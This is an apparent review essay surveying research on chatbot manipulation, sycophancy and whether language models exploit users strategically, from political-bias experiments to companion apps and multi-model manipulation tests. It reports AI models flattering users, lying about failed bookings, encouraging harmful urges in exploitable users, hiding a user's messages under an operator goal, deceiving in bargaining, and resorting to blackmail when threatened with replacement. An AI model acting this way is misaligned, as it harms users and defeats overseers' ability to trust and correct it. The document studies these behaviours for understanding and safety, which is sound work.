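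People who choose to click may also already be more doubtful, which could explain some of the gap between them and the others. The compulsory check avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. Neither version could show whether checking improves trust calibration, because the assistant always gave false information. A check that made people distrust every answer would have looked just as successful as one that helped them tell true answers from false ones.

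### When people notice and are still moved

Far more people noticed the influence in an experiment on political bias. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Each talked with a version of GPT-3.5 whose hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants completed two tasks in one session and sent about five messages on average.

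For one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage. Most began by asking the chatbot what the topic was. They rated their support on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. On topics that liberals usually favour, the conservative chatbot reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans. The coefficients were 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans, so the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot.

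The chatbot with a liberal bias did not raise support for topics that liberals favour any more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one also moved people in a liberal direction. On topics that conservatives favour, the chatbot with a conservative bias changed Democrats' views but had no clear effect on Republicans, who mostly agreed already.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked with the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6 points.

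Fisher and colleagues found no clear difference between the biased and neutral versions of the chatbot in their use of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority. The versions differed in the considerations they raised, with the conservative one talking more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. A participant watching for rhetorical tricks would have found similar ones in all three versions, so to notice the bias she would have had to think of what the chatbot was leaving out.

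After both tasks, the researchers asked participants whether the chatbot had been biased. In the groups with a biased version, 54% said that it probably or definitely had been. The chatbot had not swayed these people significantly less than the others, and Fisher and colleagues conclude that recognising the bias did not reduce its effect.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion firmly, as the researchers partly acknowledge. For example, the Democrats who gave veterans 5.5 points more numbered only about 50, and the margin of error on their average was 2.5 points either way. If half of them noticed the bias, a comparison of the two halves would have a margin of about 5 points. The people who noticed could have moved less than half as far as the others, and the comparison would probably have missed the difference.

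The analysis may also have looked for the wrong pattern. Fisher and colleagues say they added noticing to their statistical model as a control variable. In its simplest form, this tests whether people who noticed the bias ended up more liberal or more conservative overall. If noticing helped people resist, those who noticed would end up less liberal after talking with the liberal chatbot and less conservative after talking with the conservative one, and these effects could cancel out. They report that noticing had no significant effect "in any condition", so they may have tested the groups separately, but each group would then have been very small.

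Another problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that participants were not randomly assigned to notice the manipulation. Manipulation would have been easier to notice when the chatbot pushed harder, so the participants who noticed may have faced stronger pressure. If they did and still moved only as far as everyone else, noticing did protect them.

The finding about knowledge of AI is weaker still. About a third of Democrats and nearly half of Republicans said they knew more about AI than most people. Among Democrats, those who said this showed a smaller effect on conservative topics (a coefficient of −0.79). Two of the eight budget comparisons leaned the same way but did not reach the usual standard of significance. There were twelve comparisons in all, covering two kinds of topic and four budget areas for each party, and chance alone would make about one of them meet the looser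 standard the researchers used for those two. People who call themselves knowledgeable may also differ from others in education or confidence. Fisher and colleagues rightly present the result as only a hypothesis for others to test.

### Why noticing may not be enough

If a better experiment confirmed the finding about noticing, one possible reason would be that people notice too late. A user might read four arguments for cutting the education budget and realise only at the last one that they all lean the same way. By then she has used the first three to form a picture of what the city needs, and she may not remember which parts of it came from the chatbot. Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only at the end, so their data don't show when anyone noticed. Some participants may not have considered that the chatbot could be biased until they read the question.

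If timing is the problem, telling people in advance should help, but the evidence is mixed. The notice that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested roughly halved the shift in opinion. The bookshop's warning and labels made little difference, even though people saw both before they chose.

People may also recognise a slant without knowing how far to correct for it. The mayor who raised the veterans' share from 25% to 31% may know that her adviser leans conservative, but she can't tell from the conversation whether a fair adviser would have recommended 30% or 25%, because she has nothing to compare it with. Some people in her position would correct too little and others too much, so the average might look as if nobody had corrected at all. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether answers varied more among people who noticed the slant. If so, telling people how large a slant is should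 help more than telling them only that it exists.

The arguments may also persuade because of their content, regardless of who makes them. A biased adviser can still correctly point out that veterans' services are short of money, and a mayor who sees the bias but accepts the point after considering it has not shown susceptibility to manipulation. False claims can also persuade because of their content if the listener can't check them.

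*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this explanation. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. When the models were free to lie, they could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative. But when Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Only the claims it could make had changed, not its goal, so much of its persuasiveness must have come from false claims.

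A later correction also reversed the increase in belief. In the bookshop experiment, by contrast, most people kept their book after learning that it was sponsored. The correction addressed the claims themselves, whereas the disclosure revealed a motive and left the book as attractive as before. This is what we would expect if content matters more than motive, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

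The data on political bias cannot show which of the three explanations is right, because the researchers measured whether participants had noticed the bias only at the end and did not control who noticed it. Costello and colleagues show that content matters when a model is allowed to lie, but this doesn't rule out the other two explanations. A more decisive experiment would give everyone the same slanted arguments and randomly assign participants to be told about the slant before the conversation, after it or not at all. Some of those told would also learn how large the slant was. If people are swayed because they notice the slant too late, telling them beforehand should work best. If they are unsure how far to correct for it, telling them its size should help most. If the content is responsible, neither kind of notice should help much, but rebutting the arguments should.

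These explanations also have different implications for people who use the same chatbot for months. If people notice a slant too late in one conversation, they can watch for it in the next, so regular users should become harder to persuade. If they can't tell how far to correct for the slant, more conversations will help only when something outside the chatbot shows them the right answer. And if the arguments persuade through their content, even people who know the chatbot well will have to check each new claim. Participants in the emotional scenarios of Sabour and colleagues had three conversations in a row, a very short version of repeated use. They were, if anything, more likely to switch to a harmful option as they went on, though the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

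## How training for user approval can produce manipulation

In the experiments on hidden goals and political bias, chatbots steered people because researchers had instructed them to. A chatbot can also become manipulative without being instructed to, if its developer trains it on users' approval and some users approve of being misled. One team has produced this effect in simulation. A model that Meta trained on real users' approval became more effusive and less helpful, but the researchers did not check whether it treated vulnerable people differently.

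### What training maximises

When developers train a model on approval, they usually adjust it to maximise a quantity of this form:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible reply y to a conversation x. The reward r(x, y) is the reply's score, and E means the average over many conversations and replies. The model before this stage is π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the old ones. It is zero if nothing has changed and large if the new model often gives replies that the old one almost never gave. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this drift.

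Developers include the penalty for moving away from the old model because any reward only approximates what they want, and without the penalty, training can push a model towards odd text that scores well. The best possible model under this formula multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The finding by Shapira and colleagues that training can amplify sycophancy is based on this weighting.

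Truth and the user's welfare matter in this formula only if they change r. Suppose r is the chance that the user presses thumbs-up, and someone asks a chatbot to find the error in a spreadsheet. One reply identifies the error, and another convincingly describes an error that isn't there. If users rate the replies before checking them, they might approve both 80% of the time, and training wouldn't favor the correct one. They might approve a reply admitting that the chatbot can't find the error only 60% of the time, so training would make that reply rarer relative to the one that invents an error.

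In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers rewarded a model only when its answers or programs were correct. Correctness rose, but human evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators said they were unsure. The researchers conclude that the ordinary, imperfect reward had taught the model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

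### A small group that rewards flattery

The formula also allows a model to treat users differently. For example, users might ask a chatbot about putting all their savings into one company's shares, and the chatbot can warn them or praise the plan. Most prefer the warning, but a few prefer the praise, even though it harms them.

| Users | Share of all users | Approve of a warning | Approve of praise |
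|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 98% | 70% | 30% |
| Exploitable | 2% | 30% | 90% |

Before training, the chatbot praises the plan 1% of the time, and β is 0.2. For exploitable users, praise earns 0.6 more reward than a warning, so training multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.6/0.2), or about 20. The odds rise from 1:99 to roughly 20:99, a probability of 17%. For everyone else, praise earns 0.4 less reward than a warning, so the odds of praise fall by a factor of about seven.

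This works only if users' messages contain a clue about which group each user is in. Without one, the model can't treat the groups differently, and praise scores 0.38 lower than a warning on average.

| Model | Praise to most users | Praise to exploitable users | Praise overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Trained, cannot tell users apart | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Trained, can tell users apart | 0.14% | 17% | 0.5% |

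After training, the model that can tell users apart gives harmful praise half as often overall, but gives it to exploitable users 17 times as often. A developer who looked only at the average would think training had made the model safer. With β at 0.1, exploitable users would hear harmful praise 80% of the time, and the overall rate would still be only 1.6%. The penalty for drifting is also an average, so a large change for one user in fifty adds little to it and gives the developer little warning.

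To behave like this, the model only has to detect something in a user's messages, such as repeated requests for reassurance, that tends to occur in users who approve of praise. It does not need a concept of gullibility.

Shapira and colleagues took prompts that pushed a model towards a mistaken answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. A model could therefore raise its score by agreeing with the user on those prompts and correcting the user on the rest.

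### Simulated users who could be exploited

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce such a strategy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. In each round, it held conversations of one or two exchanges with simulated users. Another language model played those users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the first model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

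They chose four situations in which they expected trouble.

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as drug use | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
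| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Advice that led to a pleasant experience | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In a separate test, Google's Gemma-2 models also became much more harmful, including the largest, which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

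At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded harm. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing in users who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harm, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint.

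The researchers simulated the users because repeatedly releasing such models to real people would have been expensive and, in these situations, possibly unethical. They chose the 2% figure themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many real people reward harmful advice. They also concede that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic, since the harmful choice always turned out pleasantly. The experiment does show that if such a group exists and its members are recognizable, ordinary training can teach a model to identify and exploit them.

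Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will score it and can learn only what pleases raters on average. After months of conversation, a chatbot with a memory of its user has far more information about that person than the short descriptions in this simulation provided, though no conversation in the simulation lasted more than two exchanges.

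### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked well in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This is harder to detect than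 a lie, which the user would discover at the airport.

Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. The most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were exploitable. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left most of the harm in place. As in the worked example, a test won't trigger the behaviour unless it contains the clues that exploitable users give.

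### Approval from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta later trained a model on the approval of real users, in conversations with much less at stake. The researchers measured approval by the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's assistant. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the assistant on at least a million live prompts each.

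When hearts had a weight of 0.1 in training, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, people gave the assistant 9.7% more hearts than they gave a version trained without them. At a weight of 0.3, they gave 28% more. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method maintained helpfulness.

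The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. The formula predicts this, since people react to a reply as it appears to them.

The training unintentionally taught the assistant to say goodbye too early, because people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said it at every turn. Han and colleagues did not look for manipulation or compare how the model treated more and less vulnerable users, so their test neither confirms nor contradicts the simulation. It does show that training on approval can lead a model to exploit a superficial habit of real users.

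*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real chatbot use for signs that it might disempower users, for instance by distorting their view of reality. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. The ratings come only from people who chose to rate a reply, and they reflect how those people felt at the time. Even so, training a model on these ratings would reward potentially disempowering conversations, which developers should discourage.

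### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a company can test such a model and still release it. OpenAI released the update over a Thursday and Friday and had noticed the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

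The new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes. OpenAI had also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thinks they may have caused the problem in combination, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was a weak check because similar approval had helped train the model, and people who enjoy flattery will also enjoy it in a trial.

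In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone might give a flattering reply a thumbs-up today and regret acting on it a month later, after the rating has already been added to the training data.

OpenAI then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a launch, even if trials with users went well. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes, but it did not promise to stop training on users' ratings.

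### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Sycophancy still varies widely between models. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported tests using 3,298 scripted messages from invented users. Without a profile of the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a profile raised the rate by between 0.3 percentage points, for Claude 4.6 Opus, and 21.4, for GPT-4o Mini. The tests also included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have since released newer models.

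The models also gave in more to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Inappropriate agreement averaged 34% for those users and 14% for the most open ones. This is a mild form of treating people differently based on clues in their messages, though the experiment doesn't show whether training on approval caused it.

Companies now often have another language model score the replies in training, so a model can learn to favour agreement even when no human has approved its replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for values such as empathy and supportiveness. Its guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 20 such guides, and with 20 others that favoured the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the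 first set and 36.9% with the second. The difference is small, given that the researchers had picked values likely to encourage agreement. Guides for 20 randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

Results also depend on which kind of sycophancy a test measures. One widely used test, SycEval, mainly checks whether a model gives up a factual answer when the user objects. Another, ELEPHANT, checks whether it protects the user's self-image too much. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the two tests ranked the same models in opposite order, with Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. This could happen if a model gives way on facts but is willing to tell people they behaved badly.

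A model may change its answer because it was uncertain to begin with, rather than out of sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which just asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their classifications on average. According to the audit, SycEval also varies the timing and strength of the user's objection together, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

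These tests use scripts, whereas *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. The researchers gave models these histories and asked for new replies on personal advice and politics. The models were often more agreeable with the histories than without them. Some models also became more agreeable after an invented conversation, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so information about the user can't be the whole explanation. Length alone can't explain it either, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Neither paper measured whether anyone believed what the models wrote.

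### What operators design

An operator, the company that runs a chatbot, can also produce manipulation by asking for it. The bookshop chatbot promoted sponsored titles because of a single instruction, with no extra training. Deleting such an instruction should stop the behaviour, whereas a tendency from training recurs in other conversations and under other instructions. Instructions and training can also have opposite effects, as when OpenAI used new instructions to curb a model's flattery until it could replace the model.

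The cause is harder to identify in companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and sent a farewell after four exchanges. The researchers then checked whether the app's reply used guilt, fear of missing out or other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

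The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges with a new user, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

In a further experiment, 1,161 American adults talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes before the researchers told them to say goodbye. The chatbot gave a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones modelled on the real apps, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

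| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

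The paper's summary reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times, but the multiple is so large because people who got a neutral reply wrote almost nothing. The largest increase in time spent was 82 seconds. Participants stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, and some of the other replies provoked angry answers. Among the people who wrote back in a sample that the researchers read, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but this is little evidence about people who have used a companion for months.

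De Freitas and colleagues attribute the manipulative goodbyes to commercial design and contrast them with Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. That is plausible, but the audit recorded only the chatbots' replies, not what caused them. A company might have instructed its chatbot to keep people talking, or trained it on how long they stay. Character.ai also lets users create their own characters, and someone may have written a clingy one. Chai complicates the training explanation because it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes of the five, even though Williams and colleagues cite it as one of the few companies publicly known to have trained chatbots for engagement. Running the same model with and without an app's instructions would help separate these causes, but outsiders usually can't do that.

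Most of these companies have a reason to keep the goodbyes, whatever produced them. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in three cases, advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. The same incentive can influence the choice of training reward. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

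The last column of the table suggests that the risk of losing users would discourage companies only from the cruder tactics. Pleading and pretended force made people want to quit. The hint kept people longest and did not raise their intention to quit, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. These answers were about an imaginary app, and real users might behave differently. If they don't, a company that tracks only time spent and cancellations will drop the pleading and keep the hint.

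## Whether models exploit users strategically

Strategic exploitation means influence that a model adapts to a particular user's weaknesses to reach its own goal or its operator's. A companion app that hints it has one more thing to say just as a user leaves may be following its operator's instructions or repeating a behavior that training rewarded. Some people suspect that models have also begun to pursue goals of their own. Experiments have shown models serving an operator's hidden goal at the user's expense, but the evidence that models act against users for goals nobody gave them is much weaker.

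### What would count as strategy

A model could produce a single flattering reply with or without a plan. Evidence of strategy would be stronger if the model pursued a goal beyond pleasing the user, chose tactics that fit the user's weaknesses, kept pursuing the goal when a tactic failed, and concealed what it was doing. For example, a man might tell a budgeting chatbot that he has been lonely since his divorce and is thinking of cancelling his subscription. A chatbot that exploited him strategically might use his loneliness to keep him subscribed, try another tactic if that failed, and hide its aim.

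To test whether a chatbot has a goal other than pleasing the user, researchers need a case where the two conflict. For example, a user who wants to cancel a subscription may be happiest with quick help, which a chatbot that has learned only to win approval should give. If the chatbot keeps steering the user back to the subscription, even as the user's ratings of its replies fall, it has some other goal.

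To test whether a chatbot adapts its tactics, researchers need many versions of a man trying to cancel a subscription, identical except that some are lonely, some are short of money and some are afraid of making mistakes. An adaptive chatbot would tell the lonely ones that it will miss them and the fearful ones that cancelling often goes wrong. These matched appeals should also work better than mismatched ones; otherwise, the chatbot has detected the weakness without exploiting it.

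Persistence shows when a tactic fails. Suppose the man replies that he doesn't care whether a chatbot misses him. A chatbot that merely had a habit of clingy goodbyes would respond with more clinginess or none. If it were following a strategy, it would try other ways to get the same result, such as offering a discount or warning him about losing his records.

To test for concealment, researchers can ask the chatbot whether it is trying to keep the user from leaving, then compare its answer with its instructions and with any reasoning it wrote before replying. They can also tell the chatbot in some conversations that auditors will read the transcript, and in others that nobody will.

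Each of these signs can be innocent. A good tutor adapts to her pupils and tries another explanation when one fails, and an operator may have ordinary reasons for keeping its instructions confidential. The signs are much stronger evidence of strategic exploitation when they appear together, but studies so far have looked at only one or two at a time.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that models exploit users strategically because a model continues patterns it has learned from text, which includes sales pitches, break-up scenes and stories in which a machine pleads for its life. When a user says goodbye to a character written as a devoted friend, a guilt-inducing reply may simply be what usually comes next in such text. Users also steer these conversations without realising it, for instance by asking hopeful questions that invite a particular answer.

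To manipulate a user over several conversations, a model would also have to keep its plan between them, and most chatbots don't. Memory features carry over information about the user and earlier chats, and the model would have to work out the same plan again from that information each time.

Sceptics add that the most alarming experiments used models instructed to persuade people, sell to them or steer them towards harmful options. These results show what a model can do for someone with bad intentions, and they would be the same if models had no aims of their own.

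It is also unclear whether exploiting personal weaknesses would achieve much. Akbulut and colleagues describe the research on personalised persuasion as conflicting. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but the large political experiments of 2025 found only small effects from personalisation.

Even some people who worry about manipulation share these doubts. Alice Blair (2025), in *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, advises readers on how to protect their thinking from deceptive models, but thought it "rather unlikely" that the models of early 2025 were secretly manipulating anyone.

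### Exploitation without intention

One reply to the sceptics is that exploitation doesn't require intention. Some orchids resemble female wasps, and male wasps pollinate them while trying to mate. No orchid intends this, but the ones that fooled more wasps left more seeds. Training can shape a model in a similar way. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges only in the users who rewarded it.

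This also weakens the argument about memory. A model with a learned tendency doesn't need to remember a plan, because it will respond to the same clues in the same way tomorrow. Similarly, a shop with new staff every day can overcharge tourists for years if its price list sets higher prices for them.

The reply makes a large concession, however, by placing the goal in the training reward rather than in the model. There is then no reason to expect the model to pursue that goal by means that training never rewarded, just as an orchid does not try a new lure when the wasp flies off. On this view, a model would conceal something only where concealment had earned approval in training.

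The way a model is rewarded also limits what it could learn to do over months. Training that rewards single replies doesn't favour a reply that displeases the user now but makes him more dependent months later. A reader commenting on Raymond Douglas's essay *Persona Parasitology*, which is about AI characters that seem to spread themselves, argues that a model could learn to make users gradually more susceptible only if its reward added up over many conversations or reflected how engaged they were months later. The commenter thought it would be at least a couple of years before a model like GPT-4o could do this reliably. A company that trains on long-term retention would create the kind of long-term reward this requires.

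Exploitation harms users equally whether or not the model intends it, but intention affects how the developer can fix it. A learned habit should change when the reward changes, but a model pursuing a goal of its own might find ways around the new training.

### The case that models have aims

Those who think models may already have such goals point to tests in which models deceived people without being told to. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) cites several, including one by Lynch and colleagues in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. Blackmail depends on knowing a person's weak point, and avoiding replacement is a goal well beyond pleasing a user.

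Sceptics can answer that a machine that faces replacement and has access to someone's secret is a thriller plot, and that the model resorted to blackmail because it was continuing the story. Researchers could help test this by changing the scenario so that it no longer resembles fiction but the model still faces replacement. If the blackmail disappears, the sceptics are probably right.

Models can also mislead careful readers. Blair asked OpenAI's o3-mini for deceptive arguments about machine learning, Blair's own field. The model failed to deceive Blair on familiar topics, but in a less familiar part of the field, Blair could not find the flaw even with a hint about which step contained it. This was one person's informal test, and the model deceived on request, so the result does not show how often models deceive without being asked.

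Blair still argues for taking precautions early, because serious deception is more likely in later models that can plan and recognise their own situation. Another reason for caution is that tests that find nothing are informative when a model is bad at concealment, but become less so as models get better at hiding what they do.

### Six models in six situations

Zaman and colleagues tested how manipulation varies with instructions and rewards, in a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They put six models through 13,590 scenarios and counted it as manipulation when a model distorted, withheld or arranged information in a way that undermined an informed decision. They make no claim about the models' intentions. The targets were other models, a scripted buyer and a simulated inbox, not people.

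The scenarios came from six situations:

- Two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to the value each one states, which can be higher than its true value.
- A seller answers a buyer's factual questions about a product that may be defective.
- A debater argues for a false claim in front of three jurors, which are also models.
- A villager decides how much to pay into a common fund.
- A committee member with a secret tie to one candidate rates all the candidates.
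- An assistant sorts a user's email under a hidden company instruction that counts messages on an unwelcome topic against its performance.

In every situation, the researchers varied the reward, how much manipulation would help, and whether the instructions banned manipulation, didn't mention it, or explicitly allowed it. The poster by Zaman and colleagues gives the share of bargaining rounds in which each model overstated its value by more than 10%.

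| Model | Banned | Not mentioned | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 38% | 47% |

Four of the six models often lied without being told to, but stopped when told not to. When the researchers made the penalty for overstating high enough to guarantee a loss, every model except Llama nearly stopped lying. Adjusting deception to its payoff is one part of acting strategically. But the rules of this game reward overstatement, and human negotiators also bluff about what things are worth to them. The other party was a copy of the same model, so the lies did not exploit any person's weaknesses.

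The assistant in the inbox test came closer to exploiting a user, since it hid messages from the person it worked for. The test measured how much more often the assistant buried messages on the unwelcome topic than other messages the user should have seen. With permission, the difference ranged from 25 percentage points for DeepSeek to 72 for Llama, with Gemini and Grok in between. Claude stayed at zero under nearly all conditions, and GPT-5.5 was also near zero with permission. Llama's difference was still about 20 points when its instructions said never to let the topic affect how it handled a message. The company set the goal in this test, so the results concern operators who use a model against its users.

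Zaman and colleagues found no general tendency for some models to manipulate more than others across situations. For each of the first five situations, leaving out the inbox, they ranked the models by how much they manipulated when permitted to. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. For example, the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sale.

That is decent evidence against a strong general tendency, but the scoring may explain part of the result. The village score counts what a model kept for itself, the committee score is a private rating given before any discussion, and the debate score is how far the jurors moved. One model might score highest through selfishness and another through skill at arguing, and there is little reason to expect selfish models to argue better. With only six models, chance can also produce correlations of 0.4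 or 0.5 in either direction, so the correlation between any two situations is weak evidence on its own.

Models can still differ clearly within one kind of test. In *CogManip* (2026), an AI judge scored 13 models on 1,000 scenarios each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored significantly higher than the others, including GPT-5.4, which is about as capable in general. A good score on one kind of test may not carry over to another, so a buyer choosing a model for customer service would learn more from a test on customer service.

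The factors that increased manipulation also varied by situation. In the sale, false and misleading answers depended mainly on how bad the product was. In bargaining, the penalty mattered most, and in the village and the inbox, the instructions did. Zaman and colleagues propose that, in general, how much manipulation would help matters most where a model can gain by misstating facts, while instructions and rewards matter most where it can gain by misrepresenting its own actions. They correctly predicted the inbox result in advance. But with only six situations, the overall difference between the two kinds of situation could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

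They also conclude that just telling a model it will be judged on some measure has no effect, but their inbox results don't fully support this. The average effect was small, but Gemini and Grok responded to the stated incentive about as strongly as to changes in what the instructions allowed. Writing "user satisfaction is your primary metric" into a chatbot's instructions may therefore not be harmless.

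### Whether manipulation works on people

Tests between machines can't show whether any of this influences people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, each of whom took part in one session about public policy, investing or a health supplement. Some talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro instructed to pursue a covert goal using particular manipulative cues. Others talked with a version that had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to deceive. The rest read one-sided information cards.

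An AI judge found at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use such cues and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. The judge assessed only the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its accuracy only on those. A goal alone can therefore bring out manipulative language, but the experiment did not measure how often such language appears in ordinary use, where a chatbot usually has no covert goal.

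More manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between the two. On investing, the version with manipulative instructions did more to strengthen preferences people already had, but it was no better at reversing them or at getting people to invest their bonus. On health, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more preferences than the version with only a goal, which was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in most comparisons.

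Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. Such appeals may put people off, or the model may turn to them only after gentler arguments have failed. The order of events in the transcripts could show which explanation is right. If the appeals mostly follow a refusal, the model is changing its tactics in response to resistance, but if they mostly come before one, they are probably backfiring.

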